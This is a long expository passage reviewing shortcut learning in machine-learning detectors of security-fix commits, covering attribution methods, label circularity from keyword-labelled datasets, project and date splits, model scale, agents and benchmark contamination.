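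Another experiment by Anders and colleagues helps to explain why naturally occurring cues are hard to detect. They added a small grey patch to a quarter of the aeroplane pictures in a different dataset, then searched the trained network's activations for unusual examples. This method did no better than chance. When they instead put the patch on pictures of other objects and mislabelled those as aeroplanes, the same method found them perfectly. The patch was the only evidence for the label in the mislabelled pictures, whereas the real aeroplane pictures also contained an aeroplane and so did not stand out. Commit messages resemble the harder case, because a revealing word usually accompanies a real repair.

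Clustering also needs enough examples of each kind. Delzer and Bender tested it on training sets of 800 pictures in which the cue almost always matched the label, with only eight pictures in each of the rare groups where it did not. Clustering worked poorly with such severe imbalance and with complex cues. One task was to recognise blond hair in data where hair colour was strongly correlated with gender. Gender shows in many features of a face at once, so the heatmaps did not fall into neat groups as they would with a watermark. In commit data, the rare groups would be silent fixes and ordinary commits with alarming messages, and researchers would want to know how a model behaves on those.

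Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) criticised explanation methods more broadly in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained image classifiers that demonstrably relied on planted cues, and tested whether the methods would alert a user who did not know what to look for. They found the methods ineffective, particularly when the cue was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Attribution methods also sometimes indicated that a model depended on a cue when it did not.

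The aeroplane shortcut is a partial counterexample, since nobody knew about it before the heatmaps were clustered. But the strip of sky was always at the edge of the picture, whereas a blur has no particular location. Many message cues should be more like the strip of sky, because a word such as "overflow" is a separate token that can receive its own high score. A terse or formal writing style would be harder to find. The false alarms are a concern for the Lübeck results too, because the high scores for file headers may be false alarms.

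For text, the most relevant test is *"Will You Find These Shortcuts?"* by Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2022). They inserted artificial tokens into texts so that the tokens determined the label, and confirmed that the trained models had learned this rule. A reliable attribution method should rank those tokens above all others. Some of the most popular method configurations did poorly even with simple shortcuts. A method that many researchers had considered too simple worked very well for BERT, the language model whose design CodeBERT follows. It scores each token by the L2 norm of the gradient at the actual input, without a baseline.

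It is therefore hard to judge attribution for text in general, since the results depend on the method, its settings and the model. Lapuschkin and colleagues found a similar disagreement between methods when they studied networks that played the video game Breakout, in which the player breaks through a wall of bricks with a ball. For the same network, heatmaps from relevance propagation highlighted the ball and, later in training, the tunnel that the network dug through the wall, while heatmaps from plain gradients highlighted the area around the ball and never the tunnel.

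The Lübeck analysis would therefore be more convincing if its settings had been shown to detect a known shortcut in commits. A researcher could test this fairly easily by adding an invented word to the messages of some security fixes, training a detector, and confirming that it flags ordinary commits when the word is added to them. Integrated gradients, with the same padding baseline, 50 steps and L2 norm, should then give that word a very high score. Nobody seems to have published this test for a security-fix detector.

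### Using attribution alongside ablation

Ablation can only test parts of the input that someone has thought to remove. Few people would have thought to remove one corner of a horse picture or to change how a program fills the space around an aeroplane. Attribution is most useful when researchers don't yet know what to test.

Attribution could also help identify which parts of a commit message a model relies on. The Lübeck ablation removes the whole message, so it cannot distinguish a model that responds to a description of the flaw from one that responds to a catalogue number or a developer's name. Token scores collected over thousands of commits would suggest which of these to investigate. A researcher could then replace only those words, keep the model fixed and see whether its predictions changed. If they didn't, either the high scores were misleading or the model could fall back on other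 cues.

Attribution is less useful for predicting how a detector would perform on silent fixes. The shares describe the model's output for commits it has been given, and in the toy detector, the code received the entire share on the fix that the detector missed. Testing the detector on silent fixes with reliable labels would measure its performance directly.

Attribution also cannot determine whether a cue is legitimate. Lapuschkin and colleagues also studied a network that played a pinball video game better than people do. The heatmaps showed that it ignored the flippers. It scored by repeatedly nudging the table, just gently enough to avoid the tilt penalty. The researchers note that this is a rational way to get a high score in the video game, though it would soon end the game on a real machine. Whether the strategy counts as a shortcut depends on what the network was supposed to learn,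 and a heatmap cannot show that.

Likewise, the calculation that gives the message 0.57 in the toy example would be the same whether the cue was an accurate description of a buffer overflow or a catalogue number that the dataset's compilers had searched for when they labelled the commits.

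## What the models learn from the code change alone

On familiar projects, the code-only models scored well above 0.48, the F1 from flagging every commit, so they had learned something from the code. To test whether they had learned about security, Loose and colleagues varied the projects, the models and the amount of code around each edit.

### Results on unfamiliar projects

In the earlier version of the study, the F1 of code-only models was 16% to 28% lower on the project-separated split than on the random split, depending on the model and on whether the diff kept its comments. The strict miss rate rose from about 0.85 to between 0.97 and 0.99. The F1 of message-only models fell less, by 10% to 13%.

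These percentages understate the loss, because a detector that flags every change already gets an F1 of 0.48. CodeBERT's F1 on diffs without comments fell from 0.64 to 0.53 when it was tested on new projects. If fixes make up about the same share of both test sets, its advantage over flagging everything shrank from 0.16 to 0.05, so roughly two thirds of what it had learned didn't help there.

The most likely explanation is that the models had memorised project habits, which help because some projects have a much higher share of security fixes than others. Loose and colleagues also plotted the fine-tuned model's internal representations on a map that places similar commits close together. Security fixes and other commits formed clearly separate areas when the map covered the whole dataset, but mostly overlapped when it covered only test commits from unfamiliar projects. The whole-dataset map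 is weak evidence by itself because it included commits the model had trained on. The random split is a fairer comparison because its test commits were new to the model, although their projects were familiar.

Some of the lost performance could still have come from real but narrow knowledge. A model might learn what a memory error looks like in a video decoder but fail to recognise one in a database. Narrow knowledge and memorised style would both lower the score on the project-separated split, so the split can't be used to tell them apart.

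### Why splitting by date misleads

The split by date seems like the most realistic test, since a deployed detector always classifies commits made after its training data. On that split, CodeBERT's F1 from code alone was just 0.43, which might suggest that knowledge about security fixes goes out of date quickly.

Loose and colleagues checked this with a sliding window. They put the commits in date order and took three consecutive blocks, each with 20% of the data, for training, validation and testing. They then moved the window forward in steps of 5% and trained a new CodeBERT model with the same method at each position. F1 on the test block fell from 0.62 to 0.29 as the window moved.

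The mix of projects changed along with the dates because the 20 source collections cover different projects over different periods. The researchers measured the mismatch between the projects in the training and test blocks with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with nothing in common. The divergence rose from 0.28 to 0.62, and the share of test commits from projects absent from training rose from 6% to 22%.

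Security fixes also made up a smaller share of later blocks, which lowers F1 even if a model distinguishes the two kinds of commit just as well. For example, if fixes fell from 32% of commits to 10%, the F1 of a model that flags every commit would fall from 0.48 to 0.18. The strict miss rate doesn't depend on the share of fixes in this way, but it was already close to 1 and could rise only slightly.

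So the date split mixes at least three effects: ageing, unfamiliar projects and a changing share of fixes. Code-only detectors may well get worse with time, but this dataset can't show by how much. A cleaner test would keep the same projects and the same share of fixes in every period. Loose and colleagues compared models on the project-separated split rather than the date split.

### Larger models and more training data

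The earlier version compares models of 125 million to 14 billion parameters on unfamiliar projects. In the table, "added context" means the largest amount of surrounding code that the researchers supplied with each edit.

| Model | Parameters | Diff: F1 | Diff: strict miss rate | Added context: F1 | Added context: strict miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 125 million | 0.53 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.98 |
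| UniXcoder (1,024 tokens) | 125 million | 0.53 | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.97 |
| CommitBART | 140 million | 0.51 | 0.98 | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| CodeT5-Large | 770 million | 0.54 | 0.97 | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 14 billion | 0.63 | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.94 |

Prior training on commits didn't help CommitBART, and room for longer diffs didn't help UniXcoder. Only Qwen2.5-Coder stands out. Loose and colleagues call the gains from scale marginal. That seems a little harsh for F1, where Qwen2.5-Coder beats flagging everything by about three times as much as CodeBERT does, but it is fair for the detector's practical value. For the company that screens 100,000 commits, Qwen2.5-Coder would catch about 70 of the 1,000 fixes and CodeBERT about 10.

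More varied training data had a larger effect. The researchers tested CodeBERT on the diffs of fixes with a CVE identifier, the number that the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures catalogue gives to a publicly known flaw. These fixes have the most reliable labels, and none of them appeared in the training data. After training on the usual C and C++ collection, CodeBERT's F1 was 0.41, lower than flagging every commit would give. Training on 183,106 commits in many languages raised the F1 to 0.62 and reduced the strict miss rate from 0.91 to 0.82.

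The larger collection also contained many more commits from the projects in the test set. Loose and colleagues think familiarity with those projects explains the improvement better than any new understanding of code. Training on the larger collection without those projects would test their explanation directly.

The two versions report different headline results. The May 2026 version reports that all fine-tuned code-only models missed over 93% of fixes when they could flag at most 0.5% of other commits. The August version extends the comparison to 80 billion parameters and reports that they missed at least 80%. The 93% figure applied to the project-separated tests, but not to the random split, where CodeBERT missed 85%, or to the CodeBERT model trained on many languages, which missed 82%. The 80% figure is consistent with all of these results, so the change doesn't necessarily mean that detectors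 improved by that much. Even at 80%, the company's detector would miss 800 of its 1,000 fixes.

### Evidence outside the diff

Loose and colleagues replaced the unchanged lines that a diff normally shows around each edit with lines chosen for their relevance. They first added the conditions and loops that enclose the edit (control flow), and then the statements that set or use the same variables (data flow), following those links for one or two steps. These changes didn't help consistently and often lowered F1. The longer inputs may have hurt the smaller models, because the median input grew from 394 tokens to 747 and most of them accepted only 512. But Qwen2.5-Coder, which accepted up to 4,096 tokens, also did worse.

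All of the added lines came from inside the function that the programmer had changed. A function is a named block of code that other parts of a program can call, and whether it is dangerous often depends on those other parts. Risse, Liu and Böhme studied this problem in *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (2025), which covers the related task of vulnerability detection, where a model sees one function and decides whether it contains a security flaw. They surveyed 81 papers on machine learning for vulnerability detection and found that 88% defined the task this way.

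Two security researchers spent more than 150 hours examining 300 functions labelled vulnerable in three popular datasets. After setting aside the wrongly labelled ones, they had 151 vulnerable functions left, and they could not confirm the flaw in any of them from the function alone. One function, for example, divides by `num_splits` and crashes if that value is zero, but the code that calls the function may already check for this. For 137 of the 151, the missing information concerned the values passed in or the behaviour of another function. Lines from inside the changed function, like those that Loose and colleagues added, would rarely supply it.

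The researchers then took 90 functions labelled secure and tried to invent surrounding code that would make each one vulnerable. They succeeded for 82. Altogether, more than 90% of the functions were undecidable without context. This second test is rather easy to satisfy, though. In one invented program, the caller passes an empty pointer, which would crash a lot of ordinary code. A model could also make reasonable estimates about undecidable functions, because a function that copies data without checking its length is more likely to be vulnerable than one that checks.

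Risse and colleagues suspected that published models were relying on shortcuts, so they trained a simple classifier on word counts to see how well it would do. The table compares its F1 with that of the best published model on each dataset. The column for flagging everything shows the F1 from labeling every function vulnerable, calculated from the share of vulnerable functions in each dataset.

| Dataset | Vulnerable functions | Flag everything | Word counts | Best published model |
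|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | 4.5% | 0.09 | 0.86 | 0.96 |
| Devign | 47.9% | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| DiverseVul | 5.4% | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.48 |

The strongest evidence comes from BigVul, where a classifier that used word counts and ignored the structure of the code did nearly as well as a specialised model. On Devign the two scores are also close, but both are near the score for flagging everything. Accuracy is more informative there: 0.63 for word counts and 0.68 for the best model, against 0.52 for always answering "secure". On DiverseVul word counts were almost useless, so the best model must have used something else, though not necessarily an understanding of the flaw.

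Risse and colleagues saw no reason to think that judging commits instead of functions would solve the context problem. A diff contains more evidence than a single function because it shows the code before and after the change. If a programmer adds a check for zero, someone probably thought the value could be zero. But the diff may not show whether an attacker could make it zero.

Loose and colleagues looked for this problem in their own detectors' errors. In the earlier version, they inspected 50 commits that every model had misclassified. The false alarms were mostly small changes that added defensive checks (47%) or handled memory (36%), and many of these look the same as security fixes without more context. The missed fixes tended to be large changes spread over several files. In the later version, they report that 54% of the missed fixes in the CVE-confirmed set had no decisive signal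 in the diff.

Even an ideal reader of the diff could not have been sure about those fixes, so missing them is not good evidence of a shortcut. The other 46% contained a usable signal. If the same proportions held for a detector that missed 80% of all fixes, it would miss about 37% of all fixes despite a usable signal in the diff. Missing information therefore explains much of the weak performance, but a better model should still find considerably more fixes from the diff.

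A stronger model can also make good use of the right context. *VulContextBench* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collected 111 commits that introduced security flaws and marked the code elsewhere in each project that a reader would need. GPT-5.5 identified the flaw in 27.0% of samples from the diff alone and in 75.1% when it also had the marked code. The people and AI agents who chose that code already knew the flaw, so their selection was itself a hint. The commits also introduced flaws instead of repairing them. Even so, the improvement is too large to conclude from the context experiments with smaller models that context is useless.

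### Recognising a fix from memory

Loose and colleagues also tried GLM-4.7, a language model with 355 billion parameters, without fine-tuning it. They gave it the diffs from the CVE-confirmed set and asked whether each was a security fix. Its F1 was 0.61 when it answered directly and 0.59 when it reasoned step by step. Both scores were much better than the 0.41 of CodeBERT trained on the usual collection, but no better than the 0.62 of CodeBERT trained on many languages, even though CodeBERT is less than a thousandth the size of GLM-4.7. Adding context lowered both of GLM-4.7's scores. The model gave only yes-or-no answers, so the researchers could not adjust a threshold and compute its strict miss rate.

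Even the 0.61 may overstate the model's ability. Large language models train on huge amounts of public text, which probably includes both these commits and the advisories about them. This overlap is called contamination, because a test is meant to contain only unfamiliar examples. The later version gives direct evidence that it can happen. Claude Opus 4.7, a general-purpose model from Anthropic, could sometimes name the CVE identifier or the commit when given only a diff.

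A model that has memorised the advisory for a flaw can recognise the fix without working out what the code change does. This is a shortcut because it works for publicised flaws but fails for newly released fixes, when a company most needs the detector. Removing the commit message doesn't prevent this, since the diff alone can be enough for the model to recall the missing text. However, naming the CVE doesn't prove that the model depended on memory, because it might also have reached the right answer by analysing the code.

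Testing on commits from after the model's training would separate the two. Li and colleagues included 34 cases with 2026 identifiers in VulContextBench partly for this reason. If accuracy were much lower on new fixes than on old ones, with similar projects and types of flaw, that would suggest that much of the accuracy on old fixes came from memory.

### Agents that search the project

Because so much of the evidence lies outside the diff, a natural next step is to have an agent look for it. An agent is a language model that can use tools over several steps, for instance to search a project and open files. Several recent agents outperform the fine-tuned detectors, but most perform an easier task. *Beyond a Single Commit* (2026) distinguishes finding the patch for a known vulnerability from identifying silent fixes, and the best results are for the first task.

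Storhaug, Sun and Li (2026) built *Favia*, an agent that receives a CVE report and a candidate commit, explores the project as it was before the commit, and decides whether the commit fixes the reported flaw. They tested it on the ten candidates that another program ranked as most plausible for each CVE. Its best F1 was 0.56, with a recall of 0.98 and a precision of 0.39. VulFixMiner, a detector based on CodeBERT that reads only code, had an F1 of 0.06. With randomly chosen candidates, Favia's F1 rose to 0.87, because most random commits look nothing like a security fix.

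A commit to the VLC media player added a missing error check to a function that prepares text for XML. Two systems accepted it as the fix for a CVE because it looked like a security improvement, but Favia rejected it because the CVE's report described a different function in a different file. A detector of silent fixes has no such report, so it would have to judge whether the missing check was dangerous in itself.

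*PatchHolmes* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) improved on Favia by letting an agent compare 100 candidate fixes with one another. Its first choice was the right fix for 59.95% of CVEs, compared with 34.61% for Favia. It also starts from a CVE description and reads commit messages. Its first stage chooses the 100 candidates partly by a word-matching score that gives the message more than twice the weight of the diff.

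Commit messages can matter just as much to systems that trace a flaw back to the commit that introduced it. *Exploring Early Vulnerability Analysis via Automatic Identification of Vulnerability-Introducing Commits* (2026) found that methods based on language models did better on Linux, where the message of a fix often names the commit that caused the problem, than on three other datasets. One of these methods, LLMBisect, failed on a fix whose entire message was "Fixed #2581".

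Han, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *From LLMs to Agents*, tested agents on a task closer to the original one, deciding whether a commit is a security fix. The agents could request details of the diff and more information about the commit, but had no tool for exploring the rest of the project. Their false positive rates averaged 14.1%, and the lowest was 9.6%. Even at the lowest rate, an agent would raise about 9,500 false alarms on the company's 99,000 ordinary commits. The agents' average F1 was 0.47, compared with 0.52 for the same models given only the diff. In the same comparison, RepoSPD, a trained detector that adds links between functions in different files, had an F1 of 0.68 and a false positive rate of 14.6%.

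These agents used models from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may well do better. VulContextBench is the closest to a current test, since its agents had the whole project and the diff but no commit message or CVE report. GPT-5.5 judged 77% of the commits correctly and Claude Opus 4.8 judged 62% correctly. But every commit in that test had introduced a flaw, so an agent that always answered "vulnerable" would have scored 100%, and the test does not measure how many false alarms the agents would raise on ordinary commits.

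## Whether the commit message is a spurious cue

Detectors do much better with the commit message than without it, but this is a defect only if they should ignore the message. The message can be legitimate evidence, since the developer who fixed a flaw usually knows what an attacker could have done with it and can add information that is missing from the diff. The message can also be the source of the label, if the people who compiled the dataset read messages to decide what counted as a security fix. A model that uses the message then scores well by reproducing their decisions. Finally, the message can be a proxy for the repair, which works while developers describe their repairs openly and fails on silent fixes.

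The message "fix buffer overflow" may be accurate and may also be the reason the commit has its label. A model that has learned to look for those words will still miss an overflow that a developer fixes without mentioning it in the message.

### How the commits got their labels

Loose and colleagues merged existing collections, and they describe three main ways research groups had labelled them. Some groups searched for words or patterns associated with security, often in the commit messages. Others started from advisories, bug trackers and similar records, and followed links to the commits that fixed each flaw. A few used software tools or machine learning to pick out likely fixes from the code. Many groups combined these methods, and some checked at least some of their labels by hand.

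Labeling commits by keyword search can cause label circularity, in which the label comes from the same part of the input that the model reads. Suppose a group labels every commit with "overflow" in its message as a security fix. A message-only model can then reach an F1 of 1 by learning that one word, even if half of those commits have nothing to do with security. A code-only model would have to predict from the diff whether the message contains the word. Loose and colleagues describe message-based scores as circular in the later version of their study.

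Label circularity differs from leakage, a better-known error. According to *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (2026), Kaufman et al. defined leakage as information about the target that would not legitimately be available at prediction time. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2022) gives the example of a study that predicted high blood pressure partly from whether patients took drugs for it. Commit messages are not leakage by this definition, because developers publish the message and the code together. *Don't Push the Button!* (2024) also describes indirect label leakage, in which features are computed from the label, whereas a keyword search computes the label from a feature. A researcher who checked a dataset only for leakage could therefore overlook the circularity.

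This circularity can arise even when experts label the commits, as they did for SPI, the detector with separate networks for message and code. Zhou and colleagues began with 344,519 commits and filtered them to 40,523 by searching the messages for keywords, which included technical terms such as "use after free" and everyday words such as "fail", "limit" and "valid". Both fixes and ordinary commits had to pass the filter, so the presence of a keyword alone could not separate them. The circularity arose afterwards, when two security researchers independently labelled each commit and a senior colleague settled disagreements. The work took about 600 hours, or 53 seconds per commit, which leaves less than half a minute for each reading. The researchers who examined 300 functions for vulnerabilities spent about half an hour on each. At SPI's pace, labellers could read a message but could seldom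 trace what the code did, so they unsurprisingly relied mainly on the messages.

The filter also removed silent fixes. When Zhou and colleagues tested it on 238 Linux fixes with CVE identifiers, it removed 25 of them. It might remove a larger share of the fixes that never receive an advisory.

These choices affect the Lübeck ablation because its dataset includes SPI's public collection of 11,086 security fixes. In the earlier version, the dataset has about 28,400 fixes, so SPI's could make up nearly two fifths of them.

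Labels from advisories are less circular, because someone has investigated the flaw and recorded which commit fixed it. But finding that commit can still depend on its message. The patch-tracing system in *Beyond a Single Commit* starts from a CVE report, uses keywords to narrow down the commits, and then has a language model read their messages and diffs. A dataset built this way would again favour openly described fixes. Tools that label commits from the code can create the reverse problem, because a code-only model can then score well by imitating the tool. The ablation excluded collections that relied on automated tools without manual review.

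### An expert audit of the labels

For the later version, Loose and colleagues report an expert audit of 200 commits, in which the experts agreed closely (kappa = 0.89). They confirmed the label for 91.1% of the fixes with a CVE identifier but only 28.8% of those without one. Under a broader definition of a security fix, the second figure rose to 66.7%. Much of the apparent error therefore depends on how a security fix is defined. For example, a change that makes code more robust against a problem nobody has shown to be exploitable might count under a broad definition but not a strict one.

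Errors of this kind favour a model that copies the labelling process. Suppose a test set has 100 commits without a CVE that are labelled as fixes, of which only 29 are real fixes, and all of its ordinary commits are labelled correctly. A perfect detector would flag only the 29, giving it a precision of 1 but a measured recall of 0.29 and an F1 of 0.45. A model that had learned the labellers' habits would flag all 100 and score 1 on all three measures. Any model with a recall above 0.29 must have flagged some commits that the experts would reject. Loose and colleagues make the same point about high scores on these labels. The errors also affect training, because researchers keep the checkpoint that scores best on validation data with the same errors.

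A rough calculation suggests how much this could matter. SPI's collection covers only 386 CVEs, so more than a third of the fixes in the earlier version's ablation dataset probably have no CVE. If the audit's rates apply to that dataset, about two thirds of the fix labels are correct on the strict definition, and a perfect detector would have an F1 of about 0.81. CodeBERT scored 0.88 with the full commit, which is suspiciously high by comparison. On the looser definition, a perfect detector would reach about 0.90, and CodeBERT's score would no longer be suspicious. These are only estimates, because the audit was small and comes from the later version. But at scores this high, a few points of F1 may reflect agreement with the labellers more than skill at finding security fixes.

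Labelling errors do not explain the whole advantage of messages, however. On the CVE-confirmed fixes in the earlier version, CodeBERT's F1 was 0.69 from the message alone and 0.41 from the code, a wider gap than on the random split. The strict miss rates were 0.72 and 0.91, respectively. The models had still trained on the doubtful labels, but the messages evidently contained real information about well-documented fixes.

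### Four test cases for the word "spurious"

In statistics, a spurious correlation is one that is not causal. Machine learning researchers use the term more loosely. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) reviewed 287 papers and found that researchers judged a correlation by whether it holds on new data (44% of papers), whether it is relevant to the task (36%), whether it does harm (28%) or whether a human would use it (18%). Some papers used several standards, and only 4% used a causal one.

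Four commits show where the standards disagree:

- **A frank fix.** An FFmpeg developer wrote "Fix some buffer overreads" in the message of a large change. In a buffer overread, a program reads past the end of a block of memory, which can expose data or cause a crash.
- **A silent fix.** The Linux fix for CVE-2017-7187 added a missing check on the size of a command. The message explains that users control this size but does not call it a security problem.
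- **A cosmetic change.** In an invented example, a developer renames a variable and writes "Fix buffer overflow".
- **A keyword label.** In another invented example, a developer writes "Fix crash when the settings window closes twice". No attacker could exploit the crash, but a keyword search labels the commit a security fix because of the word "crash".

The correct answer depends on the task:

| Commit | Find repairs of security flaws | Find fixes that developers describe as such | Predict labels from a keyword search |
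|---|---|---|---|
| Frank fix | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Silent fix | Yes | No | No |
| Cosmetic change | No | Yes | Yes |
| Keyword label | No | No | Yes |

The frank fix has the same answer in every column, so a test set full of frank fixes cannot show which task a model has learned. The message is also hard to call spurious in this case, because it is relevant and a human reviewer would use it. *Spawrious* (2023) defines a non-causal feature as one that often occurs with a class but neither causes it nor results from it. The developer wrote about overreads because of the repair, so the message does not meet that definition. It also does not meet the one in *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), which requires that a spurious attribute not predict the label.

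The silent fix's message is equally honest, but a model goes wrong if it follows the rule that a message without security words proves a commit is ordinary. SPI's message network missed this fix. The rule fails on new data and can do harm, so it is spurious by two of the standards Bell and Wang describe. It may not be spurious by the standard of human-likeness, since a person who skimmed the messages could make the same mistake.

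The cosmetic change would fool a model that relies on the message, but a careful reviewer would notice that the code still does the same thing. Code can also mislead. Storhaug and colleagues describe a fix in the Pomm project that escapes special characters (marks them as plain text) to stop attackers from inserting their own database commands. Another commit in the project escapes slashes in a similar way but doesn't repair the reported flaw.

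The word "crash" in the last example is the clearest case of a spurious cue, because the keyword produced the label and has no bearing on whether the commit fixes a security flaw. Such cases would be common in a dataset labelled by keywords alone. Nearly all the commits in SPI's dataset had passed the keyword filter, but only 51% of the dataset's commits were security fixes. Of 1,000 random commits that passed the filter in 410 other libraries, 38% were security fixes.

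So whether a commit message is a spurious cue depends on how a model uses it and which commits the model has to classify. Bell and Wang complain that researchers who judge correlations by how well they generalise rarely specify which new data they mean. For security fixes, the answer changes if the new data are silent fixes instead of a typical mixture.

### The case for using messages

People who screen commits can see the message, and ignoring it would be a mistake. On this view, testing a classifier on code alone makes the task artificially hard, and a better goal is to extract more information from the message.

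Cui, Wu and colleagues took this approach in *VFCionX* (AAAI 2026). They note that guidelines for coordinated disclosure advise developers to leave security details out of commit messages, but developers often include them anyway. Other messages, such as "fixed #2563", are too vague to help. The number refers to an entry in the project's issue tracker, so their program fetches the description and comments from linked issues and pull requests (proposals to merge a change) and adds them to the message.

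The test covered five C and C++ projects, with 2,509 fixes linked from the US National Vulnerability Database and 22,121 other commits. The labels did not come from a keyword search, so the scores avoid the most direct form of circularity.

| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of 89 keywords | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.21 |
| Original message | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| Message with issue and pull-request text | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
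| Code, all files | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| Code, selected files | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Enriched message and selected code | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.81 |

Flagging every commit would give an F1 of about 0.18, so the keyword list was nearly useless. The message classifier must have learned more than whether an alarming word is present. Adding the linked text improved F1 by 0.04, and then adding the code improved it by another 0.02. Even the score for selected files depends partly on the message, because the language model read the enriched message before choosing the files.

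These results support using messages to detect fixes that eventually receive a CVE, but they are weaker evidence for other fixes. A fix that never got an advisory would count as an ordinary commit in this dataset, so a detector that flagged it would be marked wrong. The training and test commits also came from the same projects, with four fifths of the fixes from Linux. Some issue comments may date from after the flaw became public, and Cui and colleagues mention no cut-off date in describing their method. Including such comments would be leakage.

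False alarms limit VFCionX's practical use. It wrongly flagged about 3% of ordinary commits. A company screening 100,000 commits, 1,000 of them fixes, would find about 870 of the fixes and get nearly 3,000 false alarms. That may be acceptable if the alternative is reading every commit.

Zhou and colleagues found a similar use for SPI when an industrial partner ran it on 298,917 commits from the 410 other libraries. SPI classified 54% as ordinary, and in a manual check of 1,146 of these, 93.6% were correct. The partner could therefore set aside about half the commits with few mistakes. But all the commits had already passed the keyword filter, so the trial was a poor test of SPI on silent fixes.

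### Four conditions for a Clever Hans diagnosis

To compare a detector to Clever Hans is to claim more than that it reads the message. The comparison is justified if four conditions hold:

1. The cue comes from the person or process that produced the label.
2. The cue is easier to use than the intended evidence.
3. The test data contain the cue, with the same link to the label.
4. The link breaks when people put the model to its intended use.

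A model can learn a shortcut even if the cue and the label have different sources. The metal token in the X-ray scans, for example, came from a technician who had no part in diagnosing pneumonia. A common source makes the problem harder to fix, because more data from the same process will contain the same cue. Four more years of lessons from von Osten would only have given Hans more practice at watching him, whereas scans from more hospitals might weaken the link between the token and pneumonia.

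The horse Clever Hans meets all four conditions. Von Osten supplied both the movement that served as the cue and the reward, and watching him was easier than adding fractions. The same cue was present at the exhibitions. Pfungst broke the link between the cue and the correct answer by using questioners who did not know the answer.

For commit classifiers, the cue and the label have the same source when the labels come from keyword searches, and largely the same source when experts label commits by reading messages. The connection is weaker for CVE fixes because someone has usually investigated the flaw separately, although the message and the advisory may both draw on the developer's knowledge. *REFORMS* (2023), a set of reporting standards for science that uses machine learning, describes a similar problem in medicine. A model from the US company Epic predicted sepsis, a dangerous reaction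 to infection, partly from whether the patient had been prescribed antibiotics. Doctors typically prescribe these after they diagnose sepsis, so the prescription was a sign that the diagnosis had already been made.

Messages are also easier for a classifier to use than code. Even the word-count baseline did well on messages, while much of the evidence about a repair is outside the diff. The test data also contain the same cue, even in the project-separated split, because its training and test commits come from different projects but the same labelled collections, and so were labelled by the same methods.

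Whether the link breaks in use depends on what the detector is for. Cui and colleagues' classifier caught 82% of CVE fixes from the original message, so the link held for most of those fixes. A company that wants to find openly described fixes before the advisory appears can reasonably use such a detector if it can handle the false alarms. For silent fixes, the link is broken by definition, so the same model could be relying on a spurious cue if it were used to find them.

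## Why training settles on the message

A model trained on whole commits could come to depend on the message for at least three reasons. The message may predict the label better than the code does. Training may favour features that are easy to extract, even when a harder feature predicts just as well. Or the diff may often lack evidence for the label, leaving the model with only the message to learn from. More than one of these can be true, but they need different remedies. For example, adding silent fixes to the training data would make the message a worse predictor, but it wouldn't help if the evidence is outside the diff.

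### When following the message is the right bet

Suppose half of all commits are security fixes, the message matches the label 95% of the time, and some sign in the code matches the label 70% of the time. Suppose also that the message and the code sign are independent given the label, meaning that within fixes, and within ordinary commits, an error in one doesn't change the chance of an error in the other.

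In 1,000 commits, the message and the code will then point to different labels 320 times. The message is right in 285 of these (1,000 × 0.95 × 0.30) and the code in 35 (1,000 × 0.05 × 0.70). When the two conflict, an ideal learner that knew these rates would follow the message with 89% confidence (285/320).

This learner has no bias towards messages, but it would still follow the message every time if a researcher gave it commits with swapped messages. A model's reliance on the message therefore doesn't prove on its own that training gave the message too much weight.

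The example also reproduces the main result of the Lübeck ablation. Because the ideal learner always follows the message, it makes the same decisions, with 95% accuracy, whether or not it sees the code. The code changes only its confidence, which rises to 98% when the code and message agree. That can improve the ranking of commits, and so the strict miss rate, without improving accuracy. Similarly, adding the diff to CodeBERT's input on the random split improved the strict miss rate but hardly changed F1.

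The conclusion also holds with more realistic numbers. CodeBERT's F1 on the random split was 0.86 from the message and 0.64 from the code without comments, in both versions of the study. If precision equals recall in each case, the message and code are again independent given the label, and 32% of commits are fixes, an ideal learner would still side with the message when the two disagree. It would be 73% confident that a commit was a fix when only the message indicated one, and 79% confident that it was not a fix when only the code did.

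All of this assumes that future commits resemble the training data. Silent fixes don't, so a learner that was ideal in training would miss most of them. It would have learned a shortcut, as Geirhos and colleagues define the term, even though the training method had no flaw.

### Features that are easy to extract

Neural networks sometimes prefer a simpler feature to a more predictive one. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues showed this in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020), using artificial data in which they controlled how well each feature predicted the label and how complex it was. They measured complexity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs. A linear feature needs one, because nearly all positive examples lie on one side of a point and nearly all negative examples on the other. In a more complex feature, positive and negative examples alternate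 in seven bands, so the boundary needs six pieces.

In one experiment, the linear feature could predict 95% of the labels, while each of many banded features could predict all of them. Small networks trained on this data reached a test accuracy of about 95%. To find out why, the researchers shuffled one kind of feature at a time among the test examples, which breaks its link to the label. Shuffling the linear feature reduced accuracy to 50%, while shuffling the banded features had no effect. When the researchers removed the linear feature from the data and trained again, the networks learned the banded features and reached 100%, which shows that the easier linear feature had prevented them from learning the more predictive ones.

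The same thing happened with pictures that joined a handwritten digit to a photograph. Every 0 was paired with a car and every 1 with a truck, so either half was enough to classify the picture. Four standard image networks used only the digit, although one of them could classify the photographs alone with 95.4% accuracy. Training several networks and combining their outputs did not fix the problem, because none of them used the complex features.

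These examples are extreme by design. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, studied the trade-off in finer steps. They distinguish a feature's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, which is how easily a model can extract it. They then define shortcut bias by comparison with an ideal classifier:

bias = reliance of the model − reliance of the optimal classifier

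Reliance here measures how much more closely a classifier's decisions follow the shortcut feature than the intended one. The subtraction matters because the best possible classifier may also rely on the shortcut somewhat, as in the commit example.

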